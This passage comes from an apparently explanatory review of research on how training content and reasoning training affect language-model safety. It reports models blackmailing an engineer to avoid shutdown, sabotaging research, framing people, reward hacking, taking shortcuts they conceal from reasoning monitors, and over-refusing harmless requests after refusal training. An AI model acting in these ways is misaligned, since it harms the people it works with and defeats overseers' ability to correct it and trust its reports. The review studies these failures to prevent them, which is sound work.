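Slocum and colleagues trained models on 24 false claims, using about 40,000 synthetic documents for each. Most of the claims were taught to Llama 3.3 70B one at a time. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. To test how far this claim affected other answers, they asked the model for smart-oven software, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained this way usually gave answers consistent with the false claims, even when the connection took several steps of reasoning. They mostly kept to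 the claims when told that their training had included something false, or when another model argued with them.

The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text stating it.

Knowledge taught this way transfers much more widely than Steve Faloon's practice with digits did, but only to questions where it is relevant. The model's estimate of a bakery's budget changes because oven temperature affects that budget. The model may give bad advice about ovens without becoming any more willing to cause harm. This distinction between what a model knows and what it is willing to do is harder to maintain when the documents are about AI systems, because the model can take them as descriptions of itself.

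### Documents about how AI systems behave

Ordinary training text contains many stories about rebellious machines and many research papers about AI systems that deceive people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes models behave badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words):

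- One trained on ordinary text.
- One trained on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI.
- One trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave, which made up about 1% of the total.
- One trained on ordinary text plus the same proportion of documents about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with one good action and one bad but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of them. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

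| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. But a model choosing at random would score 50%, so the 45% for ordinary text may partly reflect confusion, and the 51% doesn't show a preference for bad actions. The clearest finding is that documents about well-behaved AI gave a small model a strong preference for the good option.

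Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. Removing text about dangerous biology protects a model's users because the model then lacks the facts, but choosing a bad action in one of these scenarios requires no special facts, since the question describes the action. Tice and colleagues note that their positive documents often show an AI system considering the bad action and deciding against it, which a model trained on filtered text would rarely have seen.

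Ordinary safety training afterwards didn't erase the difference. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the model trained with positive documents chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that behaviour may be easier to suppress in later training if the model has already learned to represent it. Adding the positive documents only in the last 1% of the original training worked almost as well as adding them throughout.

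The positive documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points. Because training was expensive, each condition had only one model, so part of any difference could be due to chance.

OpenAI then tried the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the earlier reasoning model o4-mini (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, 2026). It trained one copy on 230,000 of the positive documents, one on as many negative ones, and one on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics, programming and other subjects, with no safety training. They ended up about equally capable, so differences in ability can't explain the results.

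On the questions by Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the copies with positive and negative documents did about equally well on most tests, though the copy with negative documents did better on one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the copy with no documents, which may mean that reading about the subject helped regardless of how the AI systems in the documents behaved. When the models worked on tasks as agents, the average scores of the three copies didn't differ significantly.

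The effect therefore seems to shrink as the test becomes less like the documents. Reasoning training may also have weakened it. OpenAI's experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, and it used only one collection of documents. But it strongly supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument that a good score on written dilemmas shouldn't be treated as evidence of how a model will behave as an agent.

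### Giving reasons as well as examples

Anthropic has reported more success with other material. In 2025 tests that used fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated the cause and tried several remedies, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Both models finished their original training before the tests became public, so they couldn't have learned the scenarios from their training text.

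Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what its original training text had taught it to expect from an AI character in a dramatic story. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI character had a name other than Claude.

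The researchers first tried training the model on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which the model had a goal and an unethical way to reach it, then trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which it behaved well. This had little effect. They then generated new answers with added instructions to think about ethics and openness, and removed those instructions before training. The new examples showed the same good actions but discussed the reasons for them. The table gives the average rate of bad actions across three tests, in which the model had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

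| Training examples | Amount (tokens) | Bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good actions in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good actions with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most informative. In those conversations a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the examples look quite unlike the tests. They still worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger about situations like those in the tests. The result also depended on the answers, which a model had rewritten before training to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its models should behave. Without this rewriting, the rate of bad actions was 19%.

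In each training example, the model itself recommended a good course of action and explained why. Training on such text directly makes the model more likely to produce similar text, including when it reasons about what to do. A professor who teaches a moral argument gets no comparable training in acting on it. The success of the advice is therefore compatible with the study of ethics professors, who knew a great deal about moral arguments and behaved much like everyone else.

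Training on scenarios close to a test can also make the test misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on those scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated alignment assessment than the models trained on test-like scenarios.

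Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories in which AI characters behave well. A large collection of these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many showed an AI character handling a difficult conversation calmly. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on calm mattered or whether any stories about kind AI would have worked.

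Documents taught models what the constitution contains better than conversations with the same content did, possibly because models have learned most of their facts from documents. An assistant that states unfamiliar facts in a conversation might instead teach the model that assistants make things up. But learning the contents wasn't quite the same as adopting them. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when the researchers asked what "you" think than when they asked what Claude thinks.

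The benefits of the documents lasted through later RL, unlike in OpenAI's experiment. But this RL was designed to make the model less harmful, while OpenAI's taught only reasoning, so lessons from documents may last better when later training reinforces them.

In another experiment, the researchers modified ordinary safety training by adding tool descriptions to conversations that contained harmful requests and making the system prompts more varied. The model never needed the tools, and the users' requests stayed the same. Behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster during training, by a small but significant margin. This supports the idea that tools weaken refusals partly because safety training rarely includes them, but the varied system prompts may also have contributed to the improvement.

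All these results come from a company testing its own models, mostly in a few fictional scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues write that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

### Documents that failed to protect a model

*Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for example by making a program exit before the tests can find its errors. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether training on documents can limit the damage when a model learns to reward-hack. It built on a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that models that learned to reward-hack in programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Telling the model during training that reward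 hacking was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehavior, apparently because the hacking no longer implied anything bad about the model's character.

That remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, requires control over the later training. Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could teach a model the same idea before that training. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents describing reward hacking as a helpful way to find and fix flaws. The model seemed to accept this view. It described reward hacking positively, defended the view when challenged, and judged its own hacks more favourably.

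The researchers then trained the models with RL on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so the models had to cheat to get a high score. They rated the resulting models on ten measures of misalignment, such as framing a colleague for a crime, and averaged the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Preparation | Range of scores after learning to hack |
|---|---|
| No documents | 0.25 to 0.36 |
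| Documents approving of reward hacking | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The documents made the outcome worse. There were five training runs without documents and four with them, and the four with documents had the four highest scores. If documents made no difference, any four of the nine runs would be equally likely to come out on top, and the chance of this result would be

1 / (9 choose 4) = 1/126 ≈ 0.008

Inoculation prompts, by contrast, kept models not trained on the documents about as well aligned as models that had never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, though they described hacking favourably, strengthened the model's existing association between reward hacking and bad AI. The documents had made the model somewhat worse on one test before any RL.

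To see whether documents could influence later learning at all, the researchers wrote a second collection saying that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, a model trained on these documents judged actions this way much more often. Neither the documents alone nor learning to hack alone had this effect.

Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. Both experiments fit this conclusion, but they tested only one model on one set of programming tasks, and the two document collections differed in many other ways. A larger collection, or one about the specific hacks that the model would learn, might have worked. The evidence that the belief tests failed is stronger. In every test, the model expressed the new belief significantly more often than before it trained on the documents, but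 the results still didn't predict what it would learn next.

### When content changes behaviour

Whether training content changes behaviour depends partly on what it implies about the model. Thousands of answers without a refusal show how an assistant responds, as does an account of an AI system turning down a chance to cheat, but a false baking temperature implies nothing about the kind of assistant that believes it. Old bird names may be evidence about who is speaking, though they seem to be only factual content.

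New content is hardest to detect when it doesn't change a model's behaviour until later. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 1,000 documents about a fictional character, mixed with ordinary web text. One such character, Ducky, explained science like a rubber duck and also discouraged people from having human friends. After training on the Ducky documents, the models did neither, so a safety test at that point would have found no change in behaviour even though their knowledge had grown.

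The researchers then trained the same models to explain science like a rubber duck, using examples that never mentioned friendship. The models began telling users to let their friendships fade. Across three such characters and both models, the character's other trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to relevant questions. It never appeared in models that had the second round of training without the documents. When that round taught a similar trait instead, such as explaining science like a teacher, the other trait appeared in at most 10% of answers.

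The traits didn't have to appear in the same document. When one set of documents linked the duck style with discouraging friendships, and another linked discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, training the model on the duck style also made it recommend whisky. Someone who checked each document separately would not have found the link between the duck style and whisky.

Hahm and colleagues used invented characters and only ten test questions per trait, so the percentages are rough. But the order of the training steps resembles ordinary practice, in which one company trains a model on a large body of text and another later adjusts its tone. A safety test between the two steps measures the model's current behaviour and may miss behaviour that results from its knowledge only after the tone is adjusted.

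This gives knowledge added through training a delayed risk that a retrieved document doesn't have, since the document doesn't remain in the model after it leaves the input. When Hahm and colleagues instructed the model to show the first trait, with no further training, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. A developer could therefore run a simple check before the next round of training, by asking the model to adopt the style that round will teach and looking for any other traits that appear with it.

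## Experiments that train or prompt a model to reason more

A developer can improve a model's reasoning by letting it think for longer or by training it to reason, but only training changes the weights. In theory, a better reasoner might apply safety rules to more situations or might find ways around them, and experiments have produced examples of both.

### Thinking switched on

Some models have a setting that turns written reasoning on or off. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave four Qwen3 models the same harmful requests with reasoning on and off. The requests came from HEx-PHI, a set of 300 covering ten kinds of harm, including malicious software and reckless financial advice. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5, and answers rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

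| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on | Mathematics, off | Mathematics, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.39% | 22.94% | 8.33% | 35.09% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.76% | 15.72% | 15.00% | 43.14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.63% | 23.12% | 11.67% | 42.86% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.41% | 14.10% | 41.67% | 42.11% |

In Qwen3-32B, thinking tripled the rate of harmful answers and raised the mathematics score even more steeply. It also made all four models less safe on two other sets of harmful requests. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) found a similar drop in safety with a different test and scoring model. On questions about deception, Qwen3-8B's safety score fell from 0.90 to 0.71, where 1 is the safest.

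The last row of the table differs from the others because the rate of harmful answers nearly doubled with almost no gain in mathematics. Even that small gain is doubtful. The scores with thinking off match whole numbers of correct answers out of 60 problems, but those with thinking on only match smaller totals (24 out of 57 gives 42.11%). The researchers may have left out unfinished answers, and counting those as wrong would erase this model's gain. Thinking can therefore make a model less safe without making it better at mathematics, so the loss of safety isn't simply a result of greater ability.

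Turning thinking on or off may also change more than how much the model reasons. With thinking off, the input contains an empty space where the reasoning would go. Yan and colleagues found parts of the network that focus on this space when the model refuses, and intervening on those parts confirmed that they support refusal. Refusal in Qwen3-4B therefore seems to depend partly on the format of the input. Input format is also the most likely explanation for why models refuse less when they have tools.

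### Training on mathematics

Yan and colleagues also trained eight open models on GSM8K, a set of about 7,400 elementary-school math problems with worked solutions. The rate of harmful answers rose by about 5 percentage points on average. Since almost any further training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, this result alone doesn't show that reasoning caused the increase.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers made a second version of the data that kept the text of each problem but replaced the question. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The original question asks how many clips she sold altogether. The replacement asks what she sold, so the model only has to copy the word "clips" from the text. The table shows how many points each kind of training added to the rate of harmful answers.

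| Model | Reasoning | Copying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | +0.29 | −4.77 | 5.06 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.42 | −4.39 | 3.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.70 | −2.18 | 10.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.05 | −3.66 | 3.61 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | +5.75 | −0.55 | 6.30 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | 0.00 | −5.32 | 5.32 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.28 | +7.16 | 4.12 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +16.64 | +13.31 | 3.33 |
| Average | +5.27 | −0.05 | 5.32 |

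Reasoning training gave a worse result than copying in all eight models. If the two kinds of training were equally harmful, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The average for copying was only −0.05 because copying made six models safer and the two Mistral models considerably less safe. In the Mistral models, most of the damage from the mathematics data would apparently have happened without any reasoning. In four of the others, reasoning training barely changed the rate and looks harmful only in comparison with copying, which lowered it.

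The copying control separates the effect of learning to reason from the effect of training on similar text. The model learns no new facts from copying, because the answer is already in the input, so the control can't show whether learning facts would have done as much damage as learning to reason.

The copied answers were also single short sentences, while the mathematics answers ran to several steps, so length could explain the difference. To address this in a second control, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini edit longer worked solutions to GSM8K problems into two versions of about equal length. One version removed certain low-effort habits and the other added them. These habits included accepting a first answer without checking it, relying on familiar shortcuts and doing only part of the task. The edits were meant to keep the final answers correct.

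The rate of harmful answers fell in five of the eight models when the habits were removed and rose in all eight when they were added, though by only 0.3 points in OLMo2-1B. Averaging the individual results gives a rise of 1.8 points without the habits and 14.9 with them. The habits a model practises while reasoning therefore seem to matter more than how long it reasons. Mixtral-8x7B is a large exception, since its rate rose by 29.2 points even without the habits. The editing may also have changed the tone of the solutions. Training on careless solutions might make a model act like a careless assistant in general, much as training on old bird names made one act like a 19th-century writer.

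Yan and colleagues also suggest that training on harder problems raises the rate more, because two smaller sets of mathematics problems raised it by only about 1 point on average. But GSM8K has roughly 15 to 18 times as many problems as those sets, so the amount of training could explain the difference. In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, the rate rose least after training on GSM8K.

Reasoning and refusal seem to share parts of the network. When the researchers temporarily switched off the neurons most associated with refusal, mathematics accuracy fell by 18 points, compared with 7 when they switched off the same number of random neurons. They then measured how far training affected both abilities at once:

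RAS = 2 · S · M / (S + M)

The *reciprocal activation shift* (RAS) combines S, how much the neurons' activity shrinks on harmful requests, with M, how much it grows on mathematics problems. RAS is large only if both are large. For example, S = 4 and M = 4 give 4, but S = 1 and M = 7 give 1.75. During training, RAS had an average correlation of 0.65 with the change in harmful answers across four models. RAS isn't yet a reliable warning, because the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.89 and each model had few measurements.

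### Recognizing harm and helping anyway

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found strong evidence that a model can become less safe while still being able to identify harmful requests. It tested open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on 313 clearly harmful requests. The models these were built from gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. Yet when asked only whether each request was safe, the reasoning models correctly classified 95% to 99% as unsafe.

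In 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, the model's written reasoning contained an excuse for helping, such as an unfounded assumption that the user meant well. In more than 85% of these cases, the model also correctly described the request as harmful in its reasoning. This closely matches the prediction that a reasoning model would recall a rule, find an exception and comply. Nobody had taught the models these excuses directly, and the researchers found none of the typical phrases in the published training data of one such model, s1.1. But the other 40% to 80% of unsafe answers contained no excuse, so excuses can't fully explain why the models complied.

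*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on mathematics and code teaches a model to restate a problem and then solve it, without first deciding whether it should. The models still gave many harmful answers when asked to consider the user's intent first. In one case, the model noted that a sexist email would be unethical, then wrote it because the user had asked.

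Measurements inside the network also indicate that the models still recognize harm. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of two Qwen2.5 models. After reasoning training, a classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. Another classifier, trained to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. One possible reason is that the model now decides whether to refuse while it writes its reasoning, instead of beforehand.

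Given these results, safety tests should measure more than whether a model can identify harmful requests. A developer who checks only that would wrongly conclude that reasoning training did no damage.

### When reasoning training leaves safety intact

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found the opposite with RL. The models they studied learned from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and were rewarded only for correct answers. Their reasoning improved, and on five sets of harmful requests (1,418 in total) the models stayed as safe as before or became safer.

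Their theory resembles the one by Cheng and colleagues, with "paths" in place of strategies. Training raises the probability of paths that lead to success:

new probability of a path ∝ old probability × w,  with w = exp(success / β)

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model close to its starting point. The change in the probability of a safe answer is then

change in safety = Cov(safety, w) / average of w

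Cov is the covariance, which is zero if safe and unsafe paths are equally likely to succeed. As an invented example, suppose that half the paths succeed, and that w is 3 for those and 1 for the rest. If 90% of both groups are safe, safety stays at 90%. If only 80% of the successful paths are safe, compared with 100% of the others, safety falls from 90% to 85%:

(3 × 80% + 1 × 100%) / 4 = 85%

A harmful request usually has no checkable answer, so no path earns a reward. All the weights are therefore equal, and the theory predicts no change. But like the formal account by Chen and colleagues, the theory does not account for how training on one request affects the answers to others.

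Cho and colleagues' experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theory, but they conflict with Yong and Bach's. Two of the model series that Yong and Bach found unsafe, UniReason and Nemotron, had learned to reason through RL alone. However, Huan and colleagues built UniReason from a model that had not had the usual chat and safety training, so its unsafe answers may not represent a loss of safety. Some of the models that Cho and colleagues tested also began without such training and had little safety to lose. Cho and colleagues also stopped training early, and the models might have drifted further in a longer run. RL on checkable tasks can preserve safety, but developers shouldn't assume that it will.

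SFT on reasoning doesn't always make models less safe either. Zhu and colleagues looked for models whose safety fell while their reasoning scores held steady or improved. They found this pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights. They didn't find it in the 14-billion version, in Gemma or Ministral models similar in size to the 3-billion Qwen model, or in that Qwen model after training on different mathematics data. Some of these cases didn't fit the pattern because reasoning got worse. Ministral, for example, became much worse at reasoning without giving more harmful answers. The results don't identify a kind of model that can gain reasoning safely.

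### Repairing safety and what it costs

In the two models where the damage appeared, Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent it during training. They first recorded the model's internal states on examples of refusing and of complying, and took the average difference between them as a *safety direction*. During training, they measured how far each selected layer of the network moved along this direction:

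d = (state after training − state before) · safety direction

total loss = ordinary loss + γ × average of d²

Here γ is the strength of the penalty, set to 0.5. Because d is squared, movement in either direction adds to the penalty. If two layers moved by −2 and +1, the average of d² would be 2.5 and the penalty 1.25. In the smaller model, penalizing seven layers failed because the movement continued in later ones, so the researchers extended the penalty to 14.

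| Model | Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmful answers | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Graduate-level science | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Graduate-level science | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |

The penalty restored safety at both model sizes, but the science scores ended 3.8 and 2.0 points below where they started. Those drops are only 17 and 9 fewer correct answers on a 448-question test, so the loss may be smaller than it looks. A more serious problem is that there was little reasoning gain to preserve. Ordinary training didn't clearly improve either model's science score, and most changes in competition mathematics were small compared with the variation between runs. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty also worked partly by making long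 reasoning less common. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can keep both a large reasoning gain and its safety behaviour.

Better evidence comes from a model that had gained a lot. s1.1-7B is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on about 1,000 worked solutions. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, measured both. The training had raised the average reasoning score from 40.2% to 57.8% and lowered the average share of safe answers from 82.8% to 38.3%. (Not every ability improved. On a broad academic exam, the score fell from 57.4% to 28.7%.)

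They then trained s1.1-7B on each of three existing sets of safety examples. Because another model or a person had written those examples, the researchers also made a version in which s1.1-7B rewrote the reasoning and answers in its own words before training. In the table, "original" means the examples before this rewriting.

| Safety examples | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, own words | Safe answers, original | Safe answers, own words |
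|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Training on the original DirectRefusal examples made the model very safe but cut its reasoning score to less than half its level before reasoning training. When the examples were in the model's own words, it kept about half of its gain from reasoning training and was safer than it had been before that training. Developers can therefore restore safety without losing all of the reasoning gain.

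Fraser and colleagues found a corresponding effect on safety when they trained models on ordinary instructions. Answers in the model's own words damaged safety much less than answers in unfamiliar wording. In both cases, unfamiliar text seems to disturb abilities that the training wasn't meant to change.

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had models write the safety examples. They told a model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, collected its reasoning and answer, and kept the examples that a separate safety model approved. They then trained the model on these examples without the extra instruction. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average rate of four kinds of unwanted response fell from 35.3% to 17.4%, while the reasoning score barely changed, from 64.9% to 64.4%. After training, the model still gave harmful answers to 29% of the requests in one test.

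One of the four kinds of unwanted response was refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training Qwen3-1.7B on DirectRefusal examples raised the rate of these refusals from 1.2% to 61.6%, which cancelled out the reduction in harmful answers. A model can therefore get a near-perfect safety score, such as the 99.5% above, while refusing far too much. DirectRefusal training lowered the reasoning score of Qwen3-1.7B by less than a point but that of s1.1-7B by 39 points. The two experiments used different models, but they also used different training methods. Lee and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, while Xie and colleagues changed all of the model's weights. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared *LoRA*, the method Lee and colleagues used, with full training in models of three sizes and found that LoRA largely avoided the loss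 of reasoning there too.

Restoring refusals can take very little data. Yong and Bach raised one model's refusal rates back above 95% by adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to its training, and Xie and colleagues restored refusals with ten examples. Such small numbers are easier to explain if the models still know what is harmful and only need to learn to act on it. In and colleagues used 1,000 examples to add the missing step, training the model to restate the request and judge whether it is harmful before refusing or solving it. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took about an hour on one GPU.

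But a repair that works on one model may fail on another. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, the STAR-1 examples raised the safety score of a DeepSeek model by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite model by only 0.02. Granite started out safer than the DeepSeek model but ended up less safe. The examples came from a DeepSeek model, so this may be another case of a model learning less from unfamiliar text.

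### Reasoning about written rules

Deliberative alignment makes reasoning itself part of safety training. OpenAI introduced it for its o-series models, the company's first to reason at length before answering. As OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes it, the method has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety examples.
2. It shows this model a request together with the relevant safety rules, and collects the model's reasoning and answer. A second model, which also has the rules, filters out poor examples.
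3. It removes the rules from the input and trains the model by SFT on the remaining examples. The model thus learns what the rules are and how to apply them.
4. It uses RL to improve the reasoning further, with a scoring model that can see the rules.

In OpenAI's example, a user disguises a request for help with avoiding the police. The model identifies the real request, recalls the relevant policy and refuses. This illustrates the prediction that reasoning helps models apply safety rules to more cases, since a model answering immediately might not have detected the disguise. OpenAI reported that o1, the first of these models, gave fewer harmful answers under attack than GPT-4o and two competitors' models, and refused fewer harmless requests.

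The method adds both knowledge and reasoning, because the model learns the text of the rules as well as how to think about them. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o can't separate the effects of knowledge and reasoning, and the two models also differed in other ways. The method's success does show that reasoning and safety can improve together when training teaches the model to reason about safety. Anthropic's training on ethical reasons supports the same conclusion.

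OpenAI also claimed that the training generalizes strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios, but its announcement included no figures for this. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) later tested the same idea in smaller models, with less encouraging results. Pathmanathan and Huang had larger reasoning models write examples of reasoning about safety rules, trained six small models on those examples, and tested them on three sets of harmful requests that didn't overlap with the training data.

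The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, even after RL. Many of these failures were inconsistent. When the researchers collected eight answers to each request, a good part of the requests that had first produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. A test with one answer per request can easily miss this kind of unreliability. If a model gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time, it will pass such a test on a given request nine times out of ten. But if ten users make the same request, the chance that at least one gets an unsafe answer is

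1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

When the model gave unsafe answers, its internal state was also closer to the original model's, as if the old behaviour had survived. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to select for safety, choosing from eight answers the one whose internal state least resembled the original model's. This reduced the rate of unsafe answers by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test, but it also lowered mathematics scores by about 8% and general knowledge scores by about 11%.

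A more capable teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student, but a weak teacher clearly damaged the student's general ability. The strongest student lost about half of its score on ordinary tasks after learning from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The ability to reason about rules therefore doesn't transfer from one model to another reliably and without side effects.

These tests also covered only one kind of unfamiliar situation, new harmful requests in ordinary conversation. They didn't involve tools, long tasks or rules that change after training. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) addresses changing rules, arguing that a model that has memorized one set of rules can't easily adapt when a new situation calls for different ones. It proposes giving the model the current rules when it answers and having it reason about them. Developers could then update the rules by editing a document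 instead of retraining the model, although the model would still have to follow them.

### Reading the reasoning

Written reasoning has a safety advantage over knowledge stored in the weights, because an overseer can read it. When a model reaches a harmful answer through its chain of thought, the overseer can see the argument, whereas a dangerous fact learned in training stays hidden until someone asks the right question. Retrieved documents share this advantage because they are also readable.

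To test whether another model could detect excuses in reasoning, Yong and Bach marked them by hand in 250 pieces of reasoning (almost 8,300 sentences) and had GPT-5 look for them. When GPT-5 reported that a piece contained an excuse, it was right 93.9% of the time, and it found 93.0% of the pieces that contained one. Reading the reasoning can also reveal problems that don't appear in the answer. When Jia and colleagues scored a DeepSeek reasoning model, its reasoning and answers together were clearly less safe than its answers alone.

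Overseeing a model by reading its reasoning only works if the model writes down the considerations that affect its behaviour, and training can stop it from doing so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who relied on the reasoning would have thought the model was improving while its shortcuts became harder to detect. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

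To make a reasoning model safer, Jia and colleagues used RL that scores the reasoning and the answer together. They found that the model became safer and slightly better at mathematics. However, a model could earn part of that score by writing reasoning that only looks safe. Checking for this would require comparing what the model writes with what it does.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained one copy of a model to know more and another to reason better, matched the gains, and then tested the safety of both. The 5-point rise that Yan and colleagues found after mathematics training is not directly comparable with the 3.3-point rise that Paramkusham found after training on medicine, law and finance, because the two experiments used different models, harmful requests and scoring, and did not match their capability gains.

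The copying control comes closest to a proper comparison, because it keeps the model, the training method and most of the text the same. It could become one with another version of the data, in which the passages describe invented people and events so that the model couldn't already know the answers.

| Training | Is the passage in the input? | Example question | What the model has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
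| Knowledge | No | What did Natalia sell in April? | A new fact |
| Reasoning | Yes | How many clips did she sell altogether? | How to work out an answer |
| Copying | Yes | What did she sell? | Almost nothing |

The answers in all three versions should be about the same length and in the same style, since length and style can both affect safety. To match the gains, the researchers could use an exam that mixes questions about the invented facts with new calculation problems, and stop training the first two copies when their total scores have risen equally. They would also need several families of models, because copying alone made the Mistral models less safe and the other six safer.

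If the reasoning copy became less safe while the knowledge copy stayed about as safe as the copying one, learning to reason would be the likely cause. If the knowledge and reasoning copies became less safe by the same amount, the cause would more likely be learning anything substantial.

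## Observations of released models and real incidents

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing in a small model and scored its answers. Companies change many things at once in much larger models, then connect them to systems that people depend on. Observing released models shows whether the problems found in experiments also occur in practice, how much damage they do and whether anyone notices. But an incident has no control group, so if two released models behave differently, an outside observer can't repeat the training with one part left out to find out why.

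### Medical models in charge of a robot

Several developers have trained general models further on medicine and released the resulting models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 such models with their general counterparts. In a simulated hospital room, each model controlled a robotic health attendant, a mobile robot that helps care for patients.

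The model received a description of the room, including its patients, staff and medical devices, and a list of 11 robot skills, such as picking up an object or switching a machine on or off. It then received one of 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give a patient someone else's medication. The model could refuse or reply with commands, which a dummy server acknowledged as if a robot had carried them out. The *violation rate* is the share of responses that GPT-5.4 judged to violate the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

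Medical training made no significant difference to the violation rate overall. The rate fell in only 7 of the 14 pairs, and the average change was a drop of 3.4 percentage points (p = 0.451). The direction of the change varied by family, as the table shows for five of the six.

| Medical model | Built on | Violation rate compared with the general model |
|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Llama 3 and 3.1 | lower |
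| Meditron3 | Llama 3.1 | higher |
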